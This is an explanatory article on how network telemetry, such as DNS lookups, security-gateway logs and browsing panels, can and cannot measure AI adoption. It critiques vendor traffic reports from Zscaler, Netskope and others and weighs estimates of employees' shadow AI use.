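# Using network telemetry as evidence on how fast AI is spreading through the economy

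## What does it mean to measure the spread of AI from network data?

Network telemetry is the record that a device, network, website or online service makes automatically as it runs. It includes the addresses a laptop contacts, the requests that pass through an office's internet connection and the prompts that arrive at a chatbot's servers. Companies keep these records to bill customers, find faults and stop attacks. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, several companies have also published counts from their records, which forecasters and journalists cite as evidence of how fast artificial intelligence is spreading through the economy. Telemetry counts machine events, so drawing conclusions about people or firms from it requires information that the records do not contain.

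Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population of people or firms over time. For example, Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) reports that the share of the world's working-age people who use AI rose from 16.3% to 17.8% in the first quarter of 2026. The adoption rate is the level at a given moment, measured as the share of a stated population that uses AI at all within a stated period. As of May 2026, 62% of Americans used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) at home or at work, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's running collection of surveys, *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*

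Intensity of use is how much users use AI, measured in hours, prompts, money or tokens (the pieces of text in which AI companies count and bill model input and output). It can differ greatly from adoption. Only about a quarter of the users in the Stanford collection use the tools every day, or roughly 15% of the population. *Low Barriers, High Stakes* (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, 2026) found that among nearly 10,000 German employees, 64% used AI tools and 20% used them frequently.

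An adoption rate depends on its denominator, the group it is a percentage of, so the rate can change even when behaviour doesn't. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?*, a survey of 1,163 adults in June 2025, found that 21% of all respondents used generative AI in their jobs. Among those who were working, the figure was 27% at larger firms and 29% at small businesses. Adoption rates for firms similarly depend on how the firms are counted. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, an analysis of US Census Bureau data for November 2025 to January 2026, gives a rate of 18% if every firm counts equally (firm-weighted) and 32% if each firm counts in proportion to its number of workers (employment-weighted).

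Finally, coverage is the share of the population of interest that a data source can observe. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) analyses browsing records from home computers in the United States, so a household that opens ChatGPT only on a phone looks like one that doesn't use it.

### The S-shaped curve

Adoption of a successful technology usually follows an S-shaped curve, with slow growth at first, a steep middle stretch, and a levelling-off once the remaining non-users are mostly people with little to gain. The Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, attributes the slow start among businesses to the experimenting they must do before a new tool fits into production. The usual formula is the logistic curve, A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))), where K is the ceiling, r sets the speed and m is the date at which adoption reaches half of K. Its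 proportional growth rate is r(1 − A/K). At 4% adoption, a curve with a ceiling of 40% still grows at 90% of its maximum proportional rate, and a curve with a ceiling of 80% grows at 95% of it. The main hazard of fitting such curves is that early data can barely distinguish between the two.

A levelling-off in adoption across countries does not show that adoption has reached the top of its S-curve. In *Measuring AI Diffusion*, the paper behind Microsoft's country estimates, Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) observed that adoption flattened out at around 25–40% as national income rose, and suggested a potential ceiling under current conditions. That pattern compares rich and poor countries at one time and does not track any country over time. The United Arab Emirates was already at 59% in the same data, and Microsoft put it at 70.1% in the first quarter of 2026.

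### Where AI use leaves a record

An employee who opens ChatGPT on an office laptop leaves traces in several places, and a different company usually holds each one.

The measurement point closest to the user is the laptop itself. Its operating system can log that a browser opened an AI site and how long the visit lasted. Microsoft builds its estimates from such logs, counting visits by Windows users to a list of AI sites. The logs omit phones and anyone who has switched off diagnostic data, so Misra and colleagues had to adjust for both.

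Before the browser can connect, the laptop must look up the numerical address behind the site's name in the domain name system (DNS). The operator of the lookup server, or resolver, can count requests for each name from any brand of device, but has no record of what people do after connecting. Many visits cause no lookup because devices and resolvers store and reuse recent answers. *Evaluating design decisions and bias resistance for passive DNS-based domain rankings*, by Le Pochat, Fernandez and colleagues, uses counts collected upstream of the resolver. These counts include only lookups that stored answers could not satisfy, and they mix human visits with background requests by software. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that runs a large public resolver, publishes rankings of services based on its lookups but does not give user numbers.

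To rank services, an analyst has to assign domain names to them, and some domain names serve several products. The programmer Simon Willison suspects that lookups undercount Google's Gemini, since people can also use it on google.com. Lookups can also overcount a service. Cloudflare's *ChatGPT's rivals, Kwai's quiet rise* (2025) ranks the Chinese chatbot Doubao seventh among AI services in Australia, probably in part because its international sister product, which has a different name, still uses some of the same servers.

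Cloudflare also runs a content delivery network, which answers requests on behalf of websites from servers close to the visitor. It can count requests to its customers' sites in detail, but its records don't cover sites that use another network or none.

Many employers route staff traffic through a security gateway, which checks each request against company policy and logs it. Security companies call each logged request a transaction, whether the gateway allowed or blocked it. A gateway can usually link a request to a named employee, and some gateways decrypt the traffic and inspect the prompt. Gateways do not log requests made from a personal phone on a mobile network. The log therefore leaves out much shadow use, which is AI use for work through tools or accounts that the employer has not approved or cannot see.

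Browsing panels collect data from people who agree to be tracked. Comscore, the measurement company whose data Blank and colleagues used, offers households incentives such as free software in exchange for letting it install a program that tracks their browsing. A panel shows what people did before and after they opened the chatbot, along with their age and income, which resolver data can't show. But panels are small and self-selected, and analysts must scale the results up to a whole country.

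The AI provider's own servers hold the most detail, including the text of the prompt, the account that sent it and the number of tokens, but they cover only part of AI use. TechInformed, a trade publication, observes that OpenAI's records of its business product ChatGPT Enterprise leave out rival systems, employees' personal accounts and tools that companies build on an API (an interface through which software sends requests to a model).

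Nearly all of these measurement points miss AI that is embedded in other software. When a word processor summarises a document, the laptop contacts the word processor's maker, whose servers may then call a model through an API. The device, the resolver and often the gateway record an ordinary visit to an office program. The AI provider records a request from a corporate customer and may not know how many people are using the feature. For this reason, Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) warns that Microsoft's figures cover only selected AI websites and apps.

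### From a request to an economic effect

Between a line in a log and a statement about the economy lie five steps, and an analyst has to assume something at each.

To measure use from network data, analysts have to group requests into sessions. In a Princeton thesis, *Peeling Back the Layers*, Kitsul (2026) examined ChatGPT from inside the browser and found that a single turn of conversation triggers a fixed series of requests: one to prepare, one to carry the answer, and others to check progress and get ready for a possible next turn. The browser also exchanges traffic for start-up, analytics and bot blocking. Analysts group all this traffic by a rule of thumb. Comscore, for example, drops visits of less than three seconds and closes a session after 30 minutes of inactivity. Someone who asks a question at 9:00 and another at 9:40, with no activity in between, has two sessions under that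 rule but would have one under an hour-long limit.

Researchers then have to estimate the number of users from the sessions. Each identifier in the Comscore data belongs to a machine, but a whole family may share one machine, and one person may own a laptop, a tablet and a phone. Both are examples of what survey methodologists call coverage error, which Cross-Cultural Survey Guidelines' *Coverage error* defines as any departure from a one-to-one match between the list that researchers work from and the population they want to describe.

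An analyst counting the firms that have adopted AI needs a threshold, which could be a single employee using a free account or a decision by management. A firm can meet one test without meeting the other. TechInformed reports that Census researchers found some businesses where workers used AI for their tasks without any firm-level adoption, and others where the firm had adopted AI but no worker used it for tasks.

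The task someone used AI for is even harder to identify, because most observers cannot read the prompt. Blank and colleagues compared what households browsed in the 30-minute intervals around a visit to ChatGPT with the browsing of similar households that never used ChatGPT. They concluded that people mostly used it during productive activities such as education and job search. The inference is sensible, but it assumes that the pages visited around a chat indicate the chat's purpose.

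The economic effect comes last, and telemetry is least useful for measuring it. Blank and colleagues could measure how adopters reallocated their time online, but had no record of what they accomplished. To estimate the effect on efficiency, they used a model of how households divide their time, which implied that ChatGPT made productive online tasks 76% to 176% more efficient for adopters. The wide range suggests that the estimate depends heavily on the model. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also regards widespread adoption as "neither necessary nor sufficient" for broader economic impact, so a high adoption rate alone doesn't establish an economic effect.

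### The traffic identity

On Princeton's campus network, Kitsul reports, Anthropic's chatbot Claude climbed from the 73rd to the 20th largest service by outbound traffic in nine months. More people may have taken it up. The same people may equally have used it more, or the software may have begun to send more data for each question. An accounting identity keeps these possibilities apart. For any observation point and any fixed period,

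recorded traffic = people × share covered × share using AI × acts per user × requests per act × share of requests correctly labelled.

An act is one thing a person sets out to do with AI, such as asking a question. The share using AI and the acts per user refer to the people and activity that the source covers. The last factor accounts for AI requests that the analyst's software fails to recognise. Requests that the software wrongly tags as AI add to the total. Automated jobs that run with no person behind them fit the formula badly, so an analyst should count them separately.

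Take a company with 10,000 employees whose gateway records requests over a month, in two successive years.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share covered | 80% | 80% |
| Share using AI | 40% | 44% |
| Acts per user | 100 | 100 |
| Requests per act | 10 | 18.2 |
| Share correctly labelled | 90% | 90% |
| Recorded requests | 2,880,000 | 5,765,760 |

Traffic has doubled. Adoption has risen by 10%, or four percentage points, which is 320 more users among the employees the gateway covers. The rest of the growth in traffic comes from an 82% rise in requests per act (1.10 × 1.82 = 2.002). A headline would be wrong to say that AI use at the company had doubled, because neither the number of users nor how often each used AI has doubled.

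An increase of 82% is plausible. AI agents, which carry out a job in many steps, multiply requests without any new users. *MINT* (Nguyen, Kempiak and colleagues, 2026) reports a coding session in which one human prompt led to 24 agent prompts in 900 seconds. If an agent job makes 24 times as many requests as a chat question, moving about 3.6% of all acts from chat to agents would raise average requests per act by 82%. The figure of 24 comes from a single session, so it shows only how large the effect could be. The number of connections also depends on how people reach a model. In the same measurements, a browser opened several connections at once for a prompt that needed only one through the API.

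Byte counts are also an unreliable measure of how many people use AI, because some chatbots send far more data than others for similar use. In *From Prompts to Packets*, Montieri, Nascita and Pescapè (2025) had volunteers generate text with the Android apps of three chatbots for ten hours each. ChatGPT produced 1,573 megabytes of traffic and Microsoft's Copilot 55, probably because ChatGPT sent long answers piece by piece as the model generated them. At those rates, one user switching from Copilot to ChatGPT would add as much traffic as more than twenty new Copilot users.

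The same experiment shows why AI traffic is hard to label. Of the connections that the ChatGPT app opened during text use, 76% went to its main chat address and 11% to an outside analytics firm that also serves other apps. Leaving the analytics firm off a list of AI addresses would miss those connections, but including it would count traffic unrelated to AI. Montieri and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise the three apps. Its score on a measure that combines missed and false identifications fell from about 92% to 71% when they hid the site names that devices normally send unencrypted. As more connections encrypt those names, recorded AI traffic could fall at some observation points even as use rises.

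To estimate the adoption rate from the identity, an analyst has to divide traffic by the other five factors, so errors in those factors multiply. Suppose the true rate is 40%, and the analyst knows the number of people exactly but has each of the other four factors 10% too high. The estimate comes out at 27%. If all four are 10% too low, it comes out at 61%. In practice some of the errors would offset one another, though this isn't guaranteed. Growth rates are easier to estimate, because any factor that stays constant cancels out when two dates are compared, even if nobody knows its value. Telemetry is therefore a better guide to change than to levels, provided that coverage, requests per act and labelling stay constant. Requests per act is unlikely to stay constant while agents spread. Traffic can also keep growing long after adoption has levelled off, because only the factors that are shares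 have a natural limit of 100%.

### Why forecasters want it, and why they check it against surveys

The main attraction of telemetry is speed. Belson's *No hallucinations here* reports that when the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, Cloudflare's daily ranking placed it ninth among AI services on January 26 and third on January 29. No survey could have been completed in those three days. Telemetry is also continuous, so a forecaster can look for the week in which a trend changed, and it records what people do rather than what they remember doing. This is useful for measuring AI use, which people may under-report because they think it looks bad, or because they do not recognise it. Brookings cites a Gallup study from late 2024 in which about 99% of Americans used a product with AI features every week, but only 36% realised that those products involved AI.

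Surveys are still the usual comparison because they start with a known population, which is hard to tie telemetry to. The Brookings respondents came from a panel that its operator recruits mainly from lists of home addresses, and the researchers weighted the answers to represent all American adults. Respondents can report use on any device, through any account, and say whether it was for work. The standard reference for American businesses is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which put adoption at about 18% of firms at the end of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve (2026).

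Surveys are not a definitive standard for judging telemetry, because their results depend on how they define AI use. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) explains that the Census Bureau's reported rate rose when the bureau broadened its question from the production of goods and services to other uses of AI. The rate could have risen even if nothing about the firms had changed. A gap between a survey and a traffic count means little until both cover the same population and period and define use the same way.

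## What do security companies' traffic reports count?

The largest numbers in discussions of AI's spread come from companies that sell security gateways. Zscaler (2026), which routes its customers' internet traffic through its own data centres, counted 989.3 billion AI and machine-learning transactions from about 9,000 organisations in 2025. That is around 300,000 logged requests per organisation per day. The total includes blocked requests and background software traffic as well as prompts.

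### How a request becomes a log entry

Suppose an employee opens ChatGPT in an office browser. The traffic first goes to the gateway, which looks up the address in a database of websites sorted by category. Zscaler's *Web Insights Logs*, a guide to the columns in the company's logs, lists two such databases, one from Zscaler and one from another vendor. If neither contains the page, software assigns a category based on the page's content. Customers can also define their own categories.

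The gateway then either decrypts the traffic or leaves it encrypted. To decrypt it, the gateway ends the employee's encrypted connection at its own server and opens a second one to the website, so it can read everything that passes between them. Employers can exempt sites from decryption. F5's *SSL Orchestrator Advanced Use Cases*, a guide to a rival product, describes a setup in which the category lookup triggers decryption of traffic to known AI tools. When traffic is decrypted, the log can include the name of the application, the action the employee took and even the text of the prompt. Without decryption, the gateway can identify the site the browser contacted but cannot separate the requests inside the connection. A customer that starts decrypting AI traffic may therefore add transactions to the count even if its staff use AI exactly as before.

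Next the gateway checks the request against the employer's rules and allows it, blocks it or shows the employee a warning. Zscaler, for example, lets employers allow the types of request that fetch pages but block those that submit text or upload files, so an employee can open a chatbot but cannot send it anything. One such visit leaves both allowed and blocked transactions in the log. Counts of users can overlap in the same way. Palo Alto Networks' *Discover Risks Posed by GenAI Apps* explains a dashboard in which one user can count as allowed, blocked or both over a day.

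Finally, the gateway writes the log entry, which includes the employee's email address if the employer requires a login and the name of the office if not. Zscaler logs each request to fetch an object as one transaction. Loading a single web page usually takes several requests, so the employee in this example has produced a few AI transactions before typing anything.

The categories also change. Zscaler moved ChatGPT from "Productivity & CRM Tools" to "AI & ML Applications", according to its *ChatGPT Application Recategorizing for Better Visibility of Cloud Applications*. Any customer that measured AI use by adding up the second category would have seen a jump on the day of the change.

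### What is in the 989.3 billion?

The breakdown below comes from Zscaler's *ThreatLabz 2026 AI Security Report* (2026), the full document behind the press release. The rows overlap because a Grammarly request, for example, is also either allowed or blocked.

| | Transactions in 2025 (billions) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| All AI and machine-learning traffic | 989.3 | 100% |
| Allowed | 601.5 | 60.8% |
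| Blocked | 387.8 | 39.2% |
| Matched no known application | 328.5 | 33.2% |
| Grammarly | 327.3 | 33.1% |
| Grammarly, blocked only | 171.2 | 17.3% |
| ChatGPT | 120.2 | 12.2% |

The 601.5 billion allowed transactions are a better starting point for measuring AI use than the blocked ones. Desai, Bates and Shanker (2026), in *AI is Now Default Enterprise Accelerator*, describe the blocked transactions as "access attempts", which suggests a person tried to use AI and failed. That is surely true of some, but software that gets no answer often retries automatically, so a single refusal can produce many log entries.

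This matters most for Grammarly, a writing assistant that checks text as the user types. It accounts for a third of all traffic and 44% of blocked traffic. Employers blocked 52% of Grammarly's requests. A copy that stays installed after an employer bans it could keep trying to contact Grammarly's servers all day, and each failed attempt would count as AI activity. Even the 156 billion Grammarly requests that got through are hard to compare with chatbot use, because writing one email can produce many requests.

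Traffic that matched no known application makes up another third of the total. Zscaler's software judged these pages to be AI-related from their text, images and other signals. Zscaler calls this group "General AI Applications" in the report's text but "General Browsing" on its chart. If the chart label is the better description, some of this traffic may come from people reading about AI rather than using it, but the published tables don't show whether it does.

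Zscaler's percentages are also hard to reconcile with its counts. *AI at Internet Scale*, a graphic summary of the findings, gives Grammarly 38.7% of traffic, but Grammarly's 327.3 billion transactions are 33.1% of the 989.3 billion total. Excluding unmatched traffic doesn't account for the difference, because it would raise Grammarly's share to 49.5%. Dividing each leading application's count by its published share gives a total of about 845 billion every time, so Zscaler seems to have used a consistent denominator that it doesn't explain. Grammarly's data volume of 3,615 terabytes is likewise 20% of the 18,033 terabytes Zscaler reports, but the published share is 37.9%. The full report also gives ChatGPT 120 billion transactions, while the press release gives it 115 billion.

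A more serious error affects the comparison of industries. Zscaler writes that finance and insurance companies blocked 39.1% of their AI transactions and that schools and universities blocked fewer than 1%. Those figures come from a column that adds up to 100% across the industries. Block rates would do that only by coincidence, so the figures must be each industry's share of all blocked transactions. On that reading, finance blocked about 152 billion of its 230 billion transactions, or 66%, and education blocked about 2.3 billion of nearly 16 billion, or roughly 15%. Zscaler's remark that AI spread through education "with very limited friction" is therefore based on a misread column. The 2025 edition has the same mistake.

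### The correction from 91% to 83%

Zscaler's headline finding, published on January 27, 2026, was that AI activity had risen 91% in a year. In February the company changed the figure to 83% in the release on its website and added a note that it had revised the calculation, without explaining why.

The new figure can be reconstructed from earlier reports. Zscaler's *ThreatLabz 2025 AI Security Report* (2025) counted 536.5 billion transactions from February to December 2024, and its *ThreatLabz 2024 AI Security Report* (2024) put January 2024 at 3.1 billion. Together they make 539.6 billion, and 989.3 billion is 83% more. The original 91% would require a 2024 total of about 517 billion, which is less than Zscaler had already reported for eleven months of that year.

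The old figure of 91% is still in circulation. It appears in the version of the release on Zscaler's investor site (2026) and in the headline of Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Threats Loom as Enterprise Usage Jumps 91%* (2026). On a promotional page, Zscaler goes further and states that "enterprise AI adoption surged by 91%", although neither the 91% nor the 83% measures how many firms or workers use AI. Even the corrected release has a subheading that describes a fourfold increase in the number of applications as a fourfold surge in AI usage.

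Zscaler made another error in its 2024 edition, which reported that monthly transactions had risen by 594.82%, from 521 million in April 2023 to 3.1 billion in January 2024. The second number is 5.95 times the first, so the increase was 495%.

### How much of the growth is real?

An 83% increase in traffic could come from more use of AI, more requests per use, a wider definition of AI or more customers. Comparing the 2025 and 2026 editions application by application helps separate these causes.

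| Transactions (billions) | Feb–Dec 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammarly | 62.5 | 327.3 | +424% |
| ChatGPT | 113.9 | 120.2 | +6% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 31.6 | 25.5 | −19% |
| DeepL (translation) | 16.0 | 27.8 | +74% |
| Codeium (coding) | 2.4 | 42.3 | +1,636% |
| No known application | 284.9 | 328.5 | +15% |
| All | 536.5 | 989.3 | +84% |

Grammarly accounted for almost 60% of the growth. Without it, the total rose by about 39%. The count for ChatGPT, which most readers probably think of when they see such a headline, hardly grew, even though the 2025 column covers an extra month. ChatGPT use may still have increased, because the data companies exchanged with it rose by 36%, from 1,481 to 2,021 terabytes. Fewer but larger requests could explain this pattern, as could longer documents and answers.

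The list of tracked applications grew from about 875 to 3,500, but this had a fairly small effect on the measured growth. The 2026 edition prints totals for 19 leading applications, and all the other named ones together made about 41 billion transactions. Seven of the 19, including the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and the customer-management tool ChurnZero, were missing from the previous edition's top 20, and they add 36 billion. If no traffic from either group had counted as AI in 2024, the longer list would explain about 17% of the growth, or 27% with the entire rise in unmatched traffic included. These are generous upper limits for the effect of new names, but they don't cover changes in how Zscaler matched traffic to names already on the list. If it assigned more web addresses to Grammarly in 2025, part of Grammarly's surge would also be an artefact.

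New customers are harder to rule out. The 83% rise compares two yearly totals, so it includes the traffic of every organisation that joined in between. If the customer base grew by 10% and newcomers resembled existing customers, traffic per customer rose by 67%. If it grew by 20%, the rise per customer was 53%. For such newcomers to explain the whole rise, Zscaler would have had to grow from about 4,900 organisations to 9,000 in one year, which is implausible. But newcomers may not be typical, and a few very large ones could add more traffic than hundreds of small ones. Existing customers can also route traffic from more of their offices through the gateway. The usual remedy is to compare only organisations that were customers throughout both years, but Zscaler doesn't publish that comparison.

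The growth rate also depends on the starting month. Zscaler's count rose from 3.7 billion in February 2024 to 82.7 billion in July, then fell to 49 billion in December. The 2025 monthly average was 82.4 billion, which is 68% above the December figure but no higher than July's. If January and February 2024 are left out as unrepresentative, the monthly average rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025. Growth within 2025 seems to have been slight. The 2026 edition's country figures imply a total of about 582 billion for June to December, if they cover all AI traffic. That would be 83 billion a month, compared with 81 billion in the first five months.

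Counting only the transactions that employers allowed raises the growth rate from the headline 83% to 180%. Employers blocked 59.9% of AI transactions in the 2025 edition and 39.2% in the 2026 edition, so allowed transactions rose from about 215 billion to 601.5 billion, while blocked ones rose by only a fifth. The 180% is not a reliable measure of growth in AI use either, because the 2024 figures have problems of their own.

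### The 36-fold increase of 2024

Zscaler's *AI in the Enterprise* (2025) reported 36 times as many AI transactions in April–December 2024 as in the same months of 2023, and attributed the increase to "the explosive growth of enterprise AI adoption". In January 2026, when the data were more than a year old, the Cloud Security Alliance published an article by Zscaler, *What AI Risks Are Hiding in Your Apps?* (2026), that repeated the figure without a date.

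The monthly counts make a 36-fold increase in adoption very hard to believe. Traffic grew 22-fold between February and July 2024, then fell 41% by December. Workers don't usually take up a technology so widely in five months and then cut back that much. A change in how traffic was counted more likely explains at least part of the jump, and there are several signs of such a change.

The first is that 53.1% of the 2024 traffic matched no known application. Without it, the 2025 edition's total would be about 14 times the previous edition's 18 billion, instead of 30 times. (The two editions cover eleven and ten months.)

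Another sign is the disappearance of Drift, a chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to customers. It made up 18.5% of AI traffic in the 2024 edition, or about 3.3 billion transactions. Employees might have generated some of these just by opening a website with a Drift window. In the next edition, Drift is missing from the top 20, where the lowest entry has 0.25 billion transactions. Either companies abandoned Drift abruptly, or Zscaler began to count it differently.

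Blocked requests to Adobe may also have played a large part. The 2025 edition reports that 68% of blocked transactions to AI domains involved a single domain, adobe.io, which Adobe's programs and other software use to exchange data. If that percentage refers to the year's 321.9 billion blocked transactions, adobe.io accounts for about 219 billion, or 41% of everything that Zscaler counted as AI. This is uncertain because the edition's denominators are unreliable. For example, it also gives ChatGPT 54% of "total blocks", which would be 174 billion, more than the 113.9 billion transactions that ChatGPT had altogether.

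A wider definition cannot explain the whole increase, because ChatGPT was on the list in both editions and its count rose roughly twelvefold, from about 9.4 billion in ten months to 113.9 billion in eleven. More ChatGPT users must have contributed to that rise. More Zscaler customers, more decryption and changes in how many requests ChatGPT's website makes may have contributed too, and we cannot tell from Zscaler's figures how much each one added.

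*GenAI traffic surged 890%*, from Palo Alto Networks, another large security company, reports much slower growth for the same year, with generative AI traffic rising roughly tenfold during 2024. The two figures needn't agree, because the companies have different customers and Zscaler's category includes older kinds of machine learning. But a forecaster who used Zscaler's figure as the growth of business AI use in 2024 would get an estimate more than three times as large as one based on Palo Alto Networks' figure.

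### Counting users and prompts

Netskope, a competitor of Zscaler, publishes figures that are closer to what a forecaster needs. Its 2026 Cloud and Threat Report uses anonymised records from its security platform for October 2024 to October 2025. The report counts people and prompts rather than all requests, so page loads and background traffic should matter much less. It also measures each organisation separately, and its main charts show the median organisation and the range of the middle half. A few giant customers, which can dominate a total like Zscaler's, barely move the median.

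Over the year, the number of people using generative AI applications in the typical organisation tripled, and the number of prompts rose from 3,000 to 18,000 a month. By then, about 15% of workers used these applications in a given month, many of them through personal accounts.

If users tripled and prompts rose sixfold, prompts per user doubled. In a hypothetical company of 1,000 people with Netskope's typical rates, 50 users sending 3,000 prompts a month would have become 150 users sending 18,000, so the average user would have gone from 60 prompts a month to 120. In the traffic identity, the sixfold increase is a threefold rise in the share using AI multiplied by a twofold rise in acts per user.

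The doubling is approximate. "Threefold" could be rounded from anything between 2.5 and 3.5, and "sixfold" from anything between 5.5 and 6.5, so prompts per user could have increased by a factor of about 1.6 to 2.6. The median organisation by users may also not be the median organisation by prompts, so dividing one median by the other may not describe any actual company. The set of customers can change here too. If Netskope signed up many companies keen on AI, the median would rise even if no existing customer had changed.

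Average prompts per user at a company could also double mainly because a small group started using AI much more, with little change among their colleagues. A 2026 report by Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, used data from the browser-security firm LayerX to measure how unevenly people use AI. The average user took part in 36 AI conversations, but half of users had 12 or fewer, and the top 5% had at least 144. The top 5% therefore accounted for at least a fifth of all conversations.

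Traffic per user has not risen equally for every kind of AI service. Netskope found that users and traffic had both tripled on Amazon Bedrock, a platform on which companies build their own AI tools, so traffic per user stayed the same. On Google's equivalent, Vertex AI, users rose sixfold and traffic tenfold, so traffic per user rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level. These platforms matter more as companies automate work. About 70% of organisations in Netskope's data connected to the address that software uses to reach OpenAI's models, and a count of people typing into chatbots would miss most of that activity.

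The number of generative AI applications that Netskope tracked rose from 317 to more than 1,600 in the year, while the number in use at the average organisation rose from 6 to 8. Most of the growth in Netskope's list was therefore not matched by growth in the number of applications that a typical company used. Zscaler treats the fourfold increase in its own list as "a meaningful indicator" of how fast AI capabilities are spreading. That may be true of the supply of AI products, but the increase is weak evidence of their use. Counts of the applications in use also differ between security companies, and Palo Alto Networks put the number at about 66 per organisation for 2024.

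Netskope also reports adoption by organisations, which changed much less. The share using ChatGPT stayed at about 77% throughout the year, while the share using Google's Gemini rose from 46% to 69%. ChatGPT's share could stay flat while the number of AI users tripled because additional users at a company that already counts as an adopter don't change the percentage.

The share of people counted as AI users also depends on the length of the period. In the LayerX data, 18% of employees wrote AI prompts weekly, 30% monthly and 41% quarterly. The monthly figure is twice Netskope's 15%. The two reports don't give enough information to tell whether the gap comes from the customers, the list of applications or the place of measurement, which is the browser for LayerX and mainly the network for Netskope.

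## How much AI use at work is hidden from employers?

Many of the workers in Netskope's count use AI through accounts their employer doesn't control. Estimates of how common this is range from about a third to more than three-quarters, partly because security companies measure shares of different things, such as users, logins or conversations. All the estimates come from monitoring software that employers installed, so they miss the use that is best hidden.

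| Form of use | Example | What the employer's systems can record |
|---|---|---|
| Unapproved tool | A salesperson tries a new AI slide-maker | The visit, if the gateway's list includes the tool |
| Personal account on an approved tool | An analyst opens ChatGPT with a private email address | The visit, and with decryption or a browser extension also the account |
| Personal phone | A manager asks a chatbot about a contract over a mobile network | Nothing |
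| Embedded AI | A word processor drafts a paragraph | Usually just ordinary traffic to the word processor's maker |
| Concealed use | A writer uses the company's own chatbot and tells nobody | Everything, though the writer's manager may never look |

These forms overlap. An employee who secretly uses an unapproved chatbot on a personal phone belongs in three rows. Embedded AI fits least well, because the employer has often bought the software and may not know about the AI feature. Employees can also add AI to their browsers themselves. LayerX's *State of AI Usage Report 2026* (2026) found that 10% of users at firms with more than 2,500 employees and 18% at firms with 1,000 to 2,500 had AI browser extensions, though they may not use them.

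There are many unapproved AI tools, but most get little use. In LayerX's *Enterprise GenAI Security Report 2025* (2025), the five most popular AI applications received 86% of requests to the top 100, and the bottom 50 received less than 1%. The estimate by Netskope (2025) that over half of "app adoption" is shadow AI is therefore a poor measure of how much AI use is unapproved, since it may count a tool with three users the same as ChatGPT. Most of the shadow use that security software can detect probably involves personal accounts on well-known tools.

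### How software recognises a personal account

A gateway generally has to decrypt traffic to identify which account an employee is using, but a browser extension can identify it directly. LayerX works inside the browser, and so does the extension used for Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report* (2026), which covers 222 companies.

In LayerX's 2025 report, 71.6% of connections were through personal accounts, meaning accounts without a company email address. By a stricter test, only 11.7% of logins went through single sign-on, a central system that gives the employer a record of each login. LayerX went too far in concluding from this that organisations have no visibility into 89% of AI usage, because a login that bypasses single sign-on can still appear in a gateway's log.

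Another test is who provides the subscription. In LayerX's 2026 data, 47.1% of conversations used personal identities, and 14.4% of the rest used a company email address on a personal plan. That second group is 7.6% of all conversations, so 54.7% in total were outside company plans. Akamai, which has bought LayerX, republishes these findings in its *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026), but wrongly describes the 14.4% as a share of all conversations. The report's finding that nearly half of conversations are personal comes from LayerX's data, so it isn't independent confirmation.

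People also use personal accounts for personal things. Harmonic Security's *Enterprise AI Provisioned. So Why Is the Work in Personal Accounts?* (2026) used a language model to sort 1.9 million minutes of AI sessions into business, personal and ambiguous use. Business use made up 64.5% of activity on personal accounts. If the same proportion held for LayerX's conversations, about 30% of all conversations would be work done on a personal account, rather than 47%.

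### Comparing the estimates

The widely quoted figure of 73.8% comes from Cyberhaven's 2024 press release, *Surge in 'Shadow AI' Accounts Poses Fresh Risks to Corporate Data*, though it is sometimes credited to Harmonic. Two more estimates date from 2025. IDM's *How GenAI Is Changing Enterprise Security Risks* reports an earlier Netskope figure, and LayerX's *Enterprise AI and SaaS Data Security Report 2025* came out in October.

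| Source | Date | Personal share | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberhaven | 2024 | 73.8% | ChatGPT usage at work |
| Netskope | October 2024 | 78% | AI users |
| LayerX | February 2025 | 71.6% | Connections to AI tools |
| Netskope, in IDM | Early 2025 | 72% | Users |
| LayerX | October 2025 | 67% | AI usage |
| Netskope | October 2025 | 47% | AI users |
| Cyberhaven | 2025 | 32.3% | ChatGPT usage |
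| LayerX | 2026 | 47.1% | AI conversations |

Some of these denominators are uncertain because the publishers describe them differently within a single report. LayerX calls its 71.6% a share of connections, logins, requests and access, even though one login can precede hundreds of requests. In October it described its 67% as a share of AI usage, of ChatGPT access and of employees. It can't be a share of employees, because only 45% of employees in LayerX's data used AI at all. Cyberhaven claims that one-third of employees access AI tools from personal accounts, but in its median company only a third of employees used AI on any account.

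The companies' figures also differ for the same product. Personal accounts made up 62% of ChatGPT conversations in LayerX's 2026 data and 32% of ChatGPT usage in Cyberhaven's data for 2025. Their Claude figures are close, at 61% and 58%. Both companies identify the account in the browser, so the ChatGPT gap more likely comes from differences between their customers than from their methods. A few large employers with company-wide ChatGPT licences could explain much of it.

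Harmonic's other publications measure only sensitive data, which the great majority of prompts don't contain, so their figures are not a guide to overall use. Harmonic Security's *What 22 Million Enterprise AI Prompts Reveal About Shadow AI in 2025* (2026) found that 16.9% of the sensitive data it detected was on free personal accounts. Smith (2025), in *AI Apps Run Rampant in the Shadows, While Corporate Controls Lag Behind*, reported 45% for personal accounts from an earlier Harmonic study.

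The data on session minutes are more useful, and they imply a low figure. Personal use took up 13.3% of all minutes, and 45.4% of that was on free or paid consumer plans, which is about 6% of all minutes. If that 6% makes up the 35.5% of personal-account activity that wasn't business, personal accounts held about 17% of all minutes and 15% of business minutes. Other readings of Harmonic Security's categories raise the share of business minutes to about a fifth. These data seem to contradict Harmonic's warning that teams overseeing only company accounts are "governing a minority of where work actually happens".

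### The same workplace, counted two ways

Suppose a company has 100 AI users. Of these, 53 use only company accounts and send 10 prompts a week each, and 47 use only personal accounts and send 30 each. Company accounts produce 530 prompts a week and personal accounts 1,410. Personal accounts are then used by 47% of users but produce 73% of prompts, so two accurate reports on this company could give very different figures, depending on whether they count users or prompts.

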